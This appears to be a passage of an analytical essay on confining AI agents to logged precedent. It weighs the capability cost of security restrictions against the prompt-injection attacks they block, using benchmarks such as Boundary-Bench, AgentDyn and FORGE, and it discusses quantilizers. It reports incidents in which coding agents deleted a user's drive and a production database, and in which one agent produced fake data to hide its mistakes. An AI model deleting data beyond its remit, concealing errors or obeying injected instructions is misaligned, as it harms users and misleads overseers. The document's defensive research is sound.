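In *Protecting Users From “Themselves”*, Enck, Rueda and colleagues (2007) present PinUP, a system that lets a program open a protected file only if a general rule or the user has allowed that program to use it. They counted the events in their own laboratory's records that would have required a permission change, but did not test PinUP on anyone. Over 114 weeks, an administrator serving 65 users would have had to make one change every 2.6 days. The average user would have approved files for the shared repositories every 8.4 days and an email attachment every two days. Professors sent far more attachments than students did, and the heaviest senders averaged three a day.

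Enck and colleagues consider this a modest burden, but they counted only sharing between people. They expected general rules to cover nearly everything one person's programs do with each other's files. *PinUP* (Enck, McDaniel and Jaeger, 2008) offers some support for this expectation, since it found that common applications often follow recognizable workflows. The email figure, however, overstates how often users do something new, because PinUP would ask again each time a user attached the same file.

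The laboratory's list also kept growing. Over the two years, the administrator created 169 repositories and added 65 users, but removed only one user from the system and made 15 removals from individual repositories. After the initial setup, changes continued at a fairly steady pace because new papers and collaborators kept arriving.

Neither study counted familiar actions, so neither gives a value for *p*. Someone who needs a new program every two and a half days may well have opened hundreds of familiar programs and files in between. A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in an afternoon, so if the same share of its actions were new, the list would block it much more often than it blocks a person.

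### From new steps to lost work

The formula treats new steps as independent, but real ones tend to come in clusters. In two weeks around January 2007, members of Enck's laboratory added 4,335 files to their repositories in only 92 requests, an average of about 47 files each. If PinUP let users approve a batch at once, as its designers proposed, most of those files would have required no extra effort.

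Clustering raises the share of tasks that pass, because a task with several new steps fails only once. Suppose 90 percent of an agent's tasks are routine, with a novelty rate of 0.1 percent, and the rest are unfamiliar, with a rate of 9.1 percent. The average rate is still 1 percent, but 81 percent of 100-step tasks now pass instead of 37 percent. Almost all of the unfamiliar tasks fail. Clustering matters less for short tasks. At a rate of 1 percent, at most 7 percent of seven-step tasks can contain a new step, however the new steps are distributed, and the formula already gives 6.8 percent.

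A block also doesn't always end the task, because the agent may have a permitted alternative. A coding agent that cannot download a package from a domain missing from its list may find a copy on a permitted one. If the agent can get around half of its blocks this way, a novelty rate of 1 percent has the same effect as a rate of 0.5 percent, and 61 percent of 100-step tasks can be completed. The alternative may be slower or give a worse result, and a count of completed tasks would miss that loss.

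At any given rate of new steps, longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted, and the users who set them may be the ones who know best what to do with an agent. Anthropic found that a prompt from a user with little expertise in the task typically led to about five actions, while an expert's led to about 12. If 1 percent of steps were new, they would interrupt about 5 percent of the novices' prompts and 11 percent of the experts'. The experts' actual rate could be higher if they ask for more unusual things, or lower if their instructions keep the agent to familiar actions.

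Counting tasks also treats them all as equally valuable. If an agent completes 95 routine jobs worth $20 each and fails at five unprecedented ones worth $500 each, it has finished 95 percent of the tasks but lost 57 percent of the value. Valuable work is not always new, and a company can estimate how much value its rule would block by pricing a sample of the tasks the rule would have stopped.

Unprecedented jobs may also be the ones an agent is most likely to get wrong. Setting up a new supplier, for example, means entering a name, an account number and payment terms that nobody has checked before, and a mistake can misdirect every later payment. If such errors are common enough, finishing all five of the $500 jobs would bring in less than $2,500, so the company would lose less than that by blocking them.

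## The measured cost of restricting agents

A researcher can measure capability cost by giving an agent the same tasks with and without a restriction and comparing the share of tasks completed (*S*), the money spent per task (*C*), the time taken per task (*T*) and the number of times per task that a person has to step in (*H*). If *u* marks the unrestricted agent and *r* the restricted one, the capability cost consists of the four differences *S*ᵤ − *S*ᵣ, *C*ᵣ − *C*ᵤ, *T*ᵣ − *T*ᵤ and *H*ᵣ − *H*ᵤ. The model, its instructions and the software around it have to be the same in both conditions, or the differences will also reflect changes in them.

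A company can combine the four only by putting a price on each. In an invented example, a rule lowers the invoice agent's completion rate from 95 to 90 percent, adds 5 cents of computing per invoice and sends one invoice in ten to a clerk for three minutes. If a completed invoice is worth $20 and the clerk costs $40 an hour, the rule costs $1.25 per invoice: $1.00 in lost work, 5 cents in computing and 20 cents in the clerk's time. The computing bill alone would leave out $1.20 of that.

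Human help can also turn a failed task into a completed one, so a completion rate means little unless it is reported with the number of interventions. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) propose reporting the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* interventions per task. At *k* = 0 the agent works alone, and with no limit on *k* the measure is the ordinary completion rate. They also count the total interventions on completed tasks. They argue that earlier studies overstated how much capability agents lose under security rules, because those studies compared restricted agents that got no help with unrestricted agents whose every action a person would have approved.

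Whether that criticism is fair depends on what a company would do without the rule. Many coding agents ask for permission before any action with serious consequences. If the company would otherwise have its agent do this, a rule that can show some of those actions to be safe saves people time, and *H*ᵣ − *H*ᵤ is negative. If the company would otherwise let the agent run unsupervised, *H*ᵤ is zero and the rule can only add interventions.

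The experiments below limit agents with fixed security settings, plans made in advance, rules about where data came from, or extra training. None of them directly tests confinement to logged behavior, because none compares new actions with a log. TraceAegis does use a log, but it classified runs that the researchers had already collected, so its tests could not show whether an agent would have recovered from a block.

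### When the usual method stops working

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, tested 12 AI models under ordinary corporate security settings. They paired each model with a harness, the software that runs it as an agent, and gave each pair 89 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark, such as compiling a program or setting up a web server. Each pair tried each task three times at each of three levels of restriction, which the researchers added to the benchmark with their tool, Boundary-Bench.

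At the first level, the agent had full administrator rights, an open network connection and permission to change any file. The second level took away the administrator rights. The third also made most of the file system read-only and blocked every internet domain except 205 and the one the harness needed to reach its vendor. The operating system enforced these limits, and nobody told the agents about them. An agent that tried something forbidden got an ordinary error message.

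At the strictest level, task success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points across all 12 pairs, and spending rose by 16 to 167 percent. The table shows four of the pairs, with the cost per completed task calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Tasks completed | Cost of all 89 tasks | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% → 74.9% | $46.20 → $123.49 | $0.63 → $1.85 |
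| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% → 74.2% | $45.59 → $58.88 | $0.61 → $0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% → 53.9% | $13.28 → $15.41 | $0.21 → $0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% → 55.1% | $113.89 → $138.21 | $1.74 → $2.82 |

Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least of the 12 models, and its spending rose by far the most. Luna's bill rose the least, by 16 percent, but it completed so many fewer tasks that each completed task cost about 55 percent more. A company that compared only success rates would choose a different model from one that compared only bills.

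The restrictions affected some tasks much more than others, which the averages do not show. Terminal-Bench comes with a worked solution for each of its 89 tasks, and Davidovich and colleagues replayed them all under the strictest settings. Fifty solutions still worked. For another 32 tasks, the researchers had to write a new solution that followed the rules. The remaining seven tasks were impossible because six required the agent to write to a protected part of the file system and one needed a file from a website that was not on the list of allowed sites.

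On the 50 tasks where the restrictions left the worked solution intact, the success rate went from 73.8 to 71.8 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. On the 32 where the restrictions broke the solution, it fell from 70.3 to 54.5 percent. Average spending on those 32 rose to 2.59 times its unrestricted level, compared with 1.14 times on the other 50. The two groups were about equally hard before the restrictions, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap.

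Averaged over the 12 pairs, the success rate across all 89 tasks fell by about 14 points. The seven impossible tasks account for a little under half of that drop, although they make up only about 8% of the tasks.

Of these experiments, the comparison between the 50 tasks and the 32 comes closest to showing what an agent loses when it can no longer use its usual method. A worked solution, like a precedent, records a method already known to succeed. The agent loses very little if the restriction still permits that method. Otherwise it has to find another permitted way, as a confined agent would if a familiar download moved to a website it had never visited.

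Agents often completed a task despite being blocked. On the 32 tasks, runs with at least one block succeeded 47 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for runs with none. Task difficulty probably explains some of that gap, since harder tasks may lead to both more blocks and more failures.

The agents in this experiment could improvise, which a confined agent might not be able to do. The team ran Luna 100 times on each of two tasks at the strictest level and read all 200 records. Nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, in which the agent abandoned the blocked route and built its tools from source code or looked for substitute data. On one task, compiling a program called CompCert, these workarounds kept the success rate at 84 percent but nearly tripled the median cost. On the other, success fell from 90 to 29 percent and the median cost tripled. A rule that allowed only exact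 matches to earlier commands would also block many of these workarounds, because nobody would have run those commands before. Under such a rule, the loss would probably be greater than the 16 points measured on the 32 tasks.

On the other hand, confinement to precedent would block the usual method less often than corporate settings do. Those settings can forbid a common method, such as installing software for the whole machine. A log of successful work would contain that method, so an agent confined to precedent could still use it.

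The worked solutions relied on 30 outside domains, but the network list contained only 9 of them. The researchers deliberately left out the other 21 to avoid tailoring the list to the test. The network restriction alone still made only one task impossible, because the agents could get equivalent files from permitted sites. Counting the domains an agent has never visited would therefore greatly overstate how many tasks it would lose.

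On the 82 solvable tasks, removing administrator rights at the second level lowered success from 72.5 to 66.9 percent, and adding a network allowlist at the third lowered it only slightly more, to 65.1 percent. The allowlist could have a larger effect on its own, because an agent without administrator rights has already lost many of the methods that the third level also blocks.

The agents rarely gave up. The share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4 to 2.7 percent, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0 to 16.4 percent and the share that produced wrong solutions rose from 12.8 to 15.5 percent. Runs that met the network block were refused 10.5 times on average, and one was refused 171 times, though installation software may have made some of these attempts automatically. Wrong solutions may be the most expensive for a company, because someone has to notice them.

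Some apparent failures came from errors in the benchmark's checks. In one task the agents built a working copy of the SQLite database, but the automatic check looked for it only where an administrator would have installed it. No restricted run passed the original check, but 81 percent passed after the researchers corrected it. Another error let 13 runs pass because they gave the right number for a dataset they had not been able to download, presumably from memory. The results for all 89 tasks use the original checks and slightly overstate the loss.

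All four authors work for Accomplish AI, which also paid for the runs, but they have published their code, so others can repeat the test. More seriously, they measured only how much the settings reduced the agents' capability, not how many attacks or accidents the settings prevented. The results come from one benchmark, with three attempts per task, so small differences between models mean little.

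### When the plan has to change

Most researchers test restrictions aimed at prompt injection on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in banking, workplace messaging, travel and office work. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it finds along the way. A defense that makes the agent stick to its first plan can therefore do well on AgentDojo even if it would fail whenever the plan had to change.

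AgentDyn, their alternative, has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require a change of plan. For example, a user asks the agent to transfer more than $500 from a bank account. The bank replies that it has emailed a one-time password, which the agent must enter to complete the payment, although the user's request didn't mention a password or an inbox.

Li and colleagues tested ten defenses, four of which restrict what the agent can do:

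- **Tool Filter** has a model read the request at the start and choose the tools the task seems to need. The agent cannot use any others.
- **CaMeL** has one model write the whole plan as a short program, using only the user's request. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material and returns values such as an email address. Other software runs the program and checks each tool call against security rules.
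- **Progent** sets rules for access to each tool and updates them as the agent works.
- **DRIFT** derives limits on actions and data from an initial plan, then uses a second component to judge whether a departure from the plan is acceptable.

The table shows the share of tasks that each of three models completed when not under attack. The last column shows the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o, the oldest of the three.

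| Restriction | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Successful attacks on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 62% | 72% | 38% |
| Tool Filter | 8% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 7% | 15% | 17% | 2% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 2% | 28% | 1% |

With GPT-4o, the agent completed 32 of 60 tasks without restrictions, 5 with Tool Filter, 0 with CaMeL, 4 with Progent and 18 with DRIFT. Tool Filter tended to remove tools that looked irrelevant at the start but were needed later, as the email tool would be in the bank example. CaMeL could not add a step to its program once the program was running. Progent had trouble setting accurate rules for so many tools, and its mistakes added up until it had blocked nearly everything useful. DRIFT could accept some changes of plan, which probably explains why it usually preserved more of the agent's ability.

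*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with when CaMeL checks security rules. A security team may require approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL checks that rule only when the program reaches the disconnection, perhaps after a long investigation. If the plan has no approval step, all the earlier work is wasted. CaMeLoT, which extends CaMeL, checks the plan against such rules before the agent calls any tools, and returns an example of a violation so that the model can repair the plan. This helps with rules known in advance, but checking the original plan cannot supply a step that becomes necessary only when the bank replies.

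The loss in ordinary work is probably smaller than on AgentDyn, where every task needs a change of plan. If only one task in ten needed one, and the others lost nothing, DRIFT's 23-point loss with GPT-4o would shrink to about 2 points. Plans can also hurt performance on simpler work, though. Kolluri and colleagues note that designs like CaMeL had already lowered completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 percent.

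The researchers also told every agent to complete its tasks without asking the user for confirmation, because agents kept stopping to ask about steps such as the one-time password. As a result, the restrictions' effect on capability showed up entirely as failed tasks. In an office, agents could have avoided some of those failures by asking someone a question that took ten seconds to answer.

Most of the paper's analysis concerns older models, which the researchers chose because developers had probably trained newer ones to resist the standard attacks. The table shows that the losses persist with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the protection becomes much less valuable. Without any defense, the standard attack succeeded only 0.9 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5. DRIFT reduced that to 0.2 percent but lowered ordinary success by 43 points, which looks like a terrible tradeoff.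 It would look better against stronger attacks, and Li and colleagues say that theirs are weak against the latest models. When they tailored attacks to the tasks, the success rate against the undefended Claude model rose to 3 percent.

These numbers are not a forecast of how confinement to precedent would perform, because a log might well contain the step that a plan leaves out. If the invoice agent has already made a few large transfers, its log will show that it opens its inbox after the bank sends a password, which nobody could have predicted from the words of the request. A precedent rule would fail in other cases, such as when the bank replaces the emailed password with a code in an app.

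### Where restrictions cost less

FIDES, a defense from Microsoft researchers, also tracks where data came from, but it lets the agent change its plan. It labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. It stores untrusted data in a variable that the agent can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. The agent may open the variable, but FIDES then treats all its later decisions as untrusted and requires a person's approval for actions with serious consequences.

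Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on FIDES. In PRUDENTIA, the agent is told about the labels and rules, and must explain why it needs to open a variable before doing so. The agent can also ask the user to vouch once for a piece of data, such as a harmless email containing ten errands, instead of asking them to approve every action that follows from it.

On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's o4-mini model, PRUDENTIA reduced the total number of interventions on completed tasks from 36.8 to 19.2, while completion fell from 75.7 to 73.2 percent. That saves about seven interventions for each task lost, which is worthwhile if approvals take long enough and the lost tasks matter little. With the o3-mini model and no human help, PRUDENTIA completed 59 percent of tasks, FIDES completed 50 percent, and an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24 percent.

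The researchers simulated user approval in these tests. They counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed that a user would say yes whenever the task ended well. Real users may refuse, take an hour to answer, or approve things without reading them, so the savings are an estimate of the requests avoided, not the working time saved. Counting interventions only on completed tasks also favors an agent that completes fewer tasks.

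On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, PRUDENTIA needed no interventions and blocked every attack. It also completed at least as many tasks as the unrestricted agent with each of the four models. With o4-mini on an imitation of Reddit, completion rose from 36 to 64 percent, because hiding the planted instructions kept them from confusing the agent. But this is about the easiest case for such a rule, because users only asked the agent to post a comment or vote for a post, and it could do either without reading any untrusted text.

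*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that checks each action against written rules just before an agent takes it. FORGE keeps a graph of which messages, files and approvals may have influenced each action. One rule might block an email to an outsider if the agent has read both a confidential file and an untrusted document. When FORGE blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which can then try something else.

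The clearest success came from simulated customer service. Three models handled 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, four times each, with and without FORGE. With FORGE, the completion rate rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on retail tasks. Typical running time rose by less than 7 percent and average cost by less than 4 percent. In the airline cases where FORGE blocked at least one action, the success rate rose by 31 percentage points.

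This benchmark was bound to be kind to enforcement. The airline's policy says which bookings an agent may cancel, and an agent that cancels the wrong one has failed the task. A correct block therefore prevents a failure and costs no useful work. (Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE than without it.)

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo with rules that check whether the user asked for an action's effect and whether the action's target came from an acceptable source. With GPT-4o, FORGE reduced task success from 83.7 to 62.5 percent and the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1 to 0.9 percent. It also increased the average run time from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds. Both with and without FORGE, the agent received the user's request again after each batch of tool results, a simple defense that comes with AgentDojo.

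Running FORGE with FIDES's rules reduced success to 33.2 percent. Under those rules, an agent that has read anything untrusted may not take any action with serious consequences, even a legitimate one. FORGE's own rules depend on the particular action and its arguments, and they stopped nearly as many attacks while reducing success much less. The 33.2 percent figure reflects only FIDES's rules, not FIDES as a whole, which can often avoid the problem by keeping untrusted text sealed off from the agent.

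Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, report a similar contrast with RANDORI, an agent that runs in a small programming language. The language attaches a label to every value and carries the labels through each calculation. They used proof-checking software to verify RANDORI's main security guarantees. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, RANDORI with its checks on completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with its checks off. Turning CaMeL's checks on halved its success rate. RANDORI also resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. Strict tracking of data therefore does not have to halve an agent's success rate, but the comparison with CaMeL does not show how much RANDORI loses relative to an unrestricted agent.

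Training can restrict an agent without blocking it so often. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 artificial tasks and penalized it for using more authority than a task required. For example, they penalized it for changing code when the task was only to read a bug report and suggest a fix. They tested it on 500 other tasks and counted a run as a safe success only if the model finished the job, showed enough evidence and stayed within its authority. The safe success rate rose from 64.4 to 98.5 percent, and the model's score on a separate test of choosing tools also rose slightly.

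This result is encouraging, but it doesn't measure capability cost as defined above, because the trained and untrained models both worked under the same rules. The researchers trained three versions and reported full results only for the best. In a smaller test, that version reached 98 percent, while the other two reached 86. On an outside benchmark that tests whether agents switch to a more powerful tool after a temporary failure, the model overreached in 45 percent of cases both before and after training. It improved only after extra training on that kind of situation. A model that has learned restraint will probably run into fewer blocks, but the company still needs the rule for when the model oversteps.

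### Cheap and expensive restrictions

Tool Filter provides the best evidence that the effect of a restriction depends as much on the tasks as on the restriction itself. In tests by Palumbo and colleagues, it lowered GPT-4o's success rate on AgentDojo only from 79 to 72 percent. On AgentDyn, it lowered the same model's rate from 53 to 8 percent. AgentDyn's tasks are longer and offer more tools, which may explain part of the difference, but the undefended agent still completed over half of them. The main difference seems to be that the tools the agent needed on AgentDyn could not be identified from the request.

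A restriction reduces an agent's capability only slightly when whoever sets it can tell in advance what the work will require. This was true of the comments and votes on WASP, and of the 50 Boundary-Bench tasks whose worked solution survived. It was also true of the airline, in a different way, because its written policy specified which actions were wrong. Restrictions reduced capability substantially when a necessary step depended on something the agent learned during the task, or when the rule blocked the usual method and left only a laborious substitute.

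What a rule checks also affects how often the agent succeeds. FORGE tested two sets of rules on the same model and tasks, and their success rates differed by nearly 30 points. The set with the higher success rate checked the particular payment or email instead of treating everything after an untrusted document as untrusted. Similarly, a precedent rule should reduce success less if it checks mainly the account number instead of every detail of an invoice.

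An agent also loses less if it learns why it was blocked. FORGE's explanations let agents get a missing approval and continue. In one test, a team of agents searching a drug database had 40 requests blocked for lack of approval over 15 runs, but still reached the right answer in every run. The blocks and retries raised the average time from 59 to 67 seconds. Boundary-Bench's agents received only ordinary error messages, and many kept trying a blocked site. No experiment here tested the same agents under the same rule with and without explanations, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

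A company could use the Boundary-Bench figures to roughly estimate its own loss. Suppose its unrestricted agent completes 74 percent of tasks, and a month of monitoring suggests that a precedent rule would leave 90 percent of tasks unaffected. Another 5 percent would need a permitted substitute for the usual method, and the last 5 percent would have no permitted method. If using the substitutes lowers the success rate by 16 points, as it did on the 32 tasks, overall completion would fall by 0.8 points. The tasks with no permitted method would lower it by another 3.7 points, more than four times as much. The company would therefore gain most by first finding the tasks that the rule makes impossible and giving the agent one safe way to do each.

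## What safety a precedent provides

Confinement to precedent is worth its capability cost only if it prevents enough harm. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. The recorded actions were harmless.
2. An action that matches a recorded one is just as harmless in new circumstances.
3. Serious harm requires at least one step without a precedent.
4. Neither the agent nor an attacker can alter the record.

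If every action in the record is harmless, and actions that match them are also harmless, then each permitted action is harmless on its own. The premise about unprecedented steps extends this to sequences of actions, and protecting the record keeps it true over time. Each premise holds for only some kinds of work, so a company has to check whether they all hold for the work its own agent does.

### Harm that nobody noticed

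A record of past invoice payments is fairly good evidence that such payments are harmless, because most wrong payments come to light within a year. An unpaid supplier complains, and the bank statement shows where the money went.

The more often an agent has repeated an action without harm, the stronger the evidence that the action is safe. If the action causes harm with probability *h* each time, independently, the chance of *n* harmless runs in a row is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. For large *n*, this falls below 5 percent once *h* exceeds about 3/*n*. Three hundred harmless payments therefore make a harm rate above 1 percent implausible. By the same standard, a single harmless payment leaves any rate up to 95 percent plausible.

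This calculation assumes that the company notices every harmful payment. If it notices only one in ten, 300 apparently harmless payments rule out only rates above 10 percent. An overpayment may not surface until the annual audit, and a supplier who was paid twice may keep quiet. The company may never trace a leaked customer list to the agent that sent it. An agent's own output can also conceal damage. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) mentions that Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database and then produced fake data that hid its mistakes.

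A company can deal with delayed harm by waiting. It might accept a payment as a precedent only after the quarter's accounts balance, and judge it by the bank's statement instead of the agent's report. But waiting limits what the agent can do, because it keeps the newest actions out of the record, and those tend to resemble current work most closely. Someone has to look for harm that never surfaces by itself, for example by investigating a random sample of recorded actions in detail.

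### A familiar command on the wrong target

A precedent is useful only if its harmlessness carries over to similar situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) formalizes this by defining a distance between situations and assuming that knowledge from one becomes less reliable in another as the distance grows. Its agent acts alone in familiar situations and asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar ones, as an AI surgeon might ask a supervising doctor. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both tend to zero, even if some errors are permanent and no situation ever recurs.

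The guarantee weakens quickly when many features of a situation matter. If situations differ along *n* dimensions, the proven limit on the average shortfall shrinks roughly as *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of steps. Reducing that limit to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps with one dimension and 10²² times as many with ten. These are worst-case figures, and a real agent may learn much faster.

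*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but may decline to act, and assumes that the outcomes of acting in two situations differ by at most *L* times the distance between them. If an action brought a benefit *b* in one situation, it cannot do net harm in any situation closer than *b*/*L*. A precedent therefore covers almost no new situations when *L* is large. If distance is measured by differences in the text of a command, *L* is enormous for deleting files, because changing a few characters can make a command delete a whole drive instead of a temporary folder.

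On 27 November 2025, for example, Google's coding agent Antigravity erased the D drive of a Greek photographer, identified as Tassos M, who was using it to build a program that would sort his photos by rating. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026), the agent was trying to clear the project's cache, which holds temporary files. It ran an ordinary Windows command that deletes a folder and everything in it, but gave the top level of the D drive as the folder. Attempts to recover the files largely failed, but the photographer had backed up most of them on another drive.

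According to The Register, Tassos M was running Antigravity in Turbo mode, which lets the agent execute commands without asking. Google said it knew of the report and was investigating. The explanation that the agent chose the wrong target comes partly from the agent's apology, which is generated text and not a diagnosis, but it fits the command the agent ran.

A tool-level rule would have permitted this deletion, while a rule that allowed deletions only inside the project's folder would have blocked it.

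Even a tool call that exactly matches a precedent can cause harm, because the call does not include everything that determines its effect. Clearing a cache folder that was previously safe to clear can destroy data if someone has since saved the only copy of a photo there. A rule could require inspecting the folder first, but its designer would have to anticipate this and every similar problem. Backing up the folder before each deletion is often simpler, because it limits the damage whatever has changed. There is no equivalent safeguard for sending an email, which nobody can reliably take back.

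### Harm made of permitted steps

Many serious accidents and crimes involve someone doing something for the first time, such as paying a new account, messaging an unknown address or deleting a whole drive. A company has also survived everything in its record, so an agent that ruins it must have done something differently. But the difference may be in how the agent combined its actions. For example, an agent that has often read confidential files and often emailed outsiders has precedents for both actions, yet it could leak a confidential file by reading it and then emailing its contents to an outsider.

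*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tested a system called the Agentic Principal Chain (APC) that looks for such combinations. APC records which types of action an agent has taken in the current session and refuses any action that would complete a prohibited combination. It also checks whether each action fits the task the user declared at the start.

Muruaga proves that APC prevents every prohibited outcome, provided that each one requires a pair of action types that is on the list. When an agent requests the later action of the pair, the earlier one is already on record, so APC refuses the request. The proof also requires APC to check actions one at a time, because two agents working at once could otherwise complete a pair between checks.

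To test the system without relying on a model to fall for an attack, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. The test covered 609 pairings of a task with an attack from AgentDojo. Data theft succeeded in 75 to 100 percent of cases without APC, depending on the attack and the setting, and never succeeded with it. APC cut the success rate from 38.6 to 4.0 percent for attacks that destroy something, and from 90.5 to 12.1 percent for attacks that tamper with things like calendars and scheduled payments.

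Eighteen attacks still succeeded. In 14 of them, the harmful action was the same type as one the task required, such as creating a calendar event, so APC could not distinguish the two actions. The other four were file deletions that completed a combination missing from the list.

On InjecAgent, another set of attacks, APC stopped all 544 attempts at data theft when the list was complete, but 39.9 percent succeeded after Muruaga removed a single pair from it. The set also contained 510 attacks in which a single action did the harm, and 60.4 percent of these got past APC even with the complete list. Muruaga treats single-action attacks as outside the system's scope because stopping them requires checking the arguments of each call.

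These results come from artificial tasks, and the same person designed the system, wrote the lists and ran the tests. They are still good evidence that harm can occur without an unprecedented step, because that conclusion depends on the attacks that succeeded, not on how well APC works elsewhere.

A precedent rule could reverse Muruaga's list and allow only combinations that appear in past runs. Leaving a combination off the list would then block useful work instead of letting an attack through. But the 14 attacks that resembled the user's task would probably still succeed, because harmless runs would contain the same combinations. Similarly, if the agent has ever sent a confidential contract to the company's outside lawyer, its log shows it opening a confidential file and then emailing an outsider. The rule has to check which file went to whom to distinguish that email from a leak.

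Harm can also come from quantity. Each order for printer paper is harmless on its own, but a thousand are an expensive mistake. Catching the mistake requires a running total, which APC keeps for a few things, including irreversible actions.

### Who can change the record

Protecting the record is easier than establishing that its contents were harmless. Software outside the model can write the log, so the agent doesn't need write access to it. APC writes an entry before it lets an action run, and blocks the action if it cannot reach the log. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changing or removing an entry in the middle creates a mismatch. The hashes alone do not reveal missing entries at the end, so Muruaga recommends keeping a copy of the latest hash somewhere independent and using storage that allows additions but no changes.

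A genuine log entry is not necessarily a good precedent. If every permitted action automatically became a precedent, a rule with flexible limits would let the agent widen those limits through its own behavior. A company can prevent this by keeping the log separate from the list of precedents. Software records every action in the log, but an action joins the list only after a person approves it or it passes a test outside the agent's control. Reviewing the 120 actions that appeared only once in the invoice company's log would take four hours at two minutes each.

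### How often a rare action may recur

The premises treat an action as either harmless or harmful. In practice, most actions carry some risk, and careful people keep their total risk low partly by rarely taking the riskiest ones. A rule that checks only whether an action has a precedent does not limit how often an agent takes it.

In 2016, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a design that preserves the safety of precedent up to a limit. It starts from a trusted base distribution *D*, where *D*(*a*) might be the probability that a trusted person would choose action *a*. The quantilizer ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction *q* of the probability under *D*. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to *D*.

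Keeping only a fraction *q* of the probability makes each remaining action 1/*q* times as likely as before, and gives the rest no chance at all. (An action on the boundary may get less than the full increase.) If *Q*(*a*) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing *a*, then *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q* for every action. Now let *c*(*a*) be the expected harm from *a*, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

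Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the trusted person's. The inequality holds for any *c*, so it applies even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

With *q* = 0.01, the agent chooses from the best 1 percent and causes at most 100 times the person's expected harm, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) also explains. If a clerk's mistakes cost an average of 2 cents per action, the agent's would cost an average of at most $2. The agent can reach this limit. Suppose a clerk is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 actions, and one of them is disastrous. If it is among the ten best-scoring actions, the agent picks it one time in ten, while the clerk picks it one time in 1,000.

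A rule that only requires an action to have occurred once gives no such limit. An agent that seeks the best score can take the same permitted action every time, however rare it was in the record. If the action made up a share *D*(*a*) of the record, an agent that always takes it does so 1/*D*(*a*) times as often as people did, and expected harm can rise by the same factor.

Suppose a clerk once paid an invoice without finding the order because the database was down, at an expected loss of $500. Averaged over a log of 10,000 actions, that loss is 5 cents per action. An agent scored on how quickly it clears invoices might skip the lookup every time, raising the expected loss to $500 per payment, 10,000 times the log's average. With a log of a million actions, the factor could be a million. A longer log therefore does not help, and it gives the agent more rare actions to choose from.

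Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, shows that this ratio also limits what anyone can guarantee about an agent that keeps to demonstrated actions. If an agent may take actions nobody has demonstrated, its possible loss has no limit. Confining it to precedent sets a limit, but that limit may be too high to be useful. The paper also shows that the demonstrations need not be harmless. If they lose at most *k* on average in ways that the agent's goal does not measure, and the unmeasured part can only be a loss, a quantilizer loses at most *k*/*q*.

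A company could approximate a quantilizer by limiting how often its agent uses each precedent. With *q* = 0.01, an action that made up one in 10,000 of the recorded actions could make up at most one in 100 of the agent's. The limit would stop the agent from skipping every lookup, but if the work changed, it could also stop the agent from doing a once-rare job as often as needed.

Carey tested quantilizers, which choose from the best of what people do, in three simple games, training each agent on a goal that differed from the real one. In one game, the agent had to make a simulated figure hop forward, but the training goal rewarded leaning forward, and an agent that maximized this fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximizing agents in all three games, which suggests that they are safer. They clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only in the hopping game, with *q* = 0.01, and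 did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

The limit also grows when an agent chooses many steps separately. With *n* steps, a particular sequence can become up to 1/*q*ⁿ times as likely as under the base distribution. If the steps are independent and their harms add up, total expected harm is still at most 1/*q* times the base distribution's. But if the harm requires a particular combination of three steps, the factor for *q* = 0.01 can reach a million. MIRI lists repeated decisions among the cases that ordinary quantilizers handle badly. Applying *q* once to whole trajectories restores the original limit, but it requires an estimate of how likely a trusted person is to produce each trajectory. A log contains few or no examples of most trajectories.

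### A learned model of trusted people

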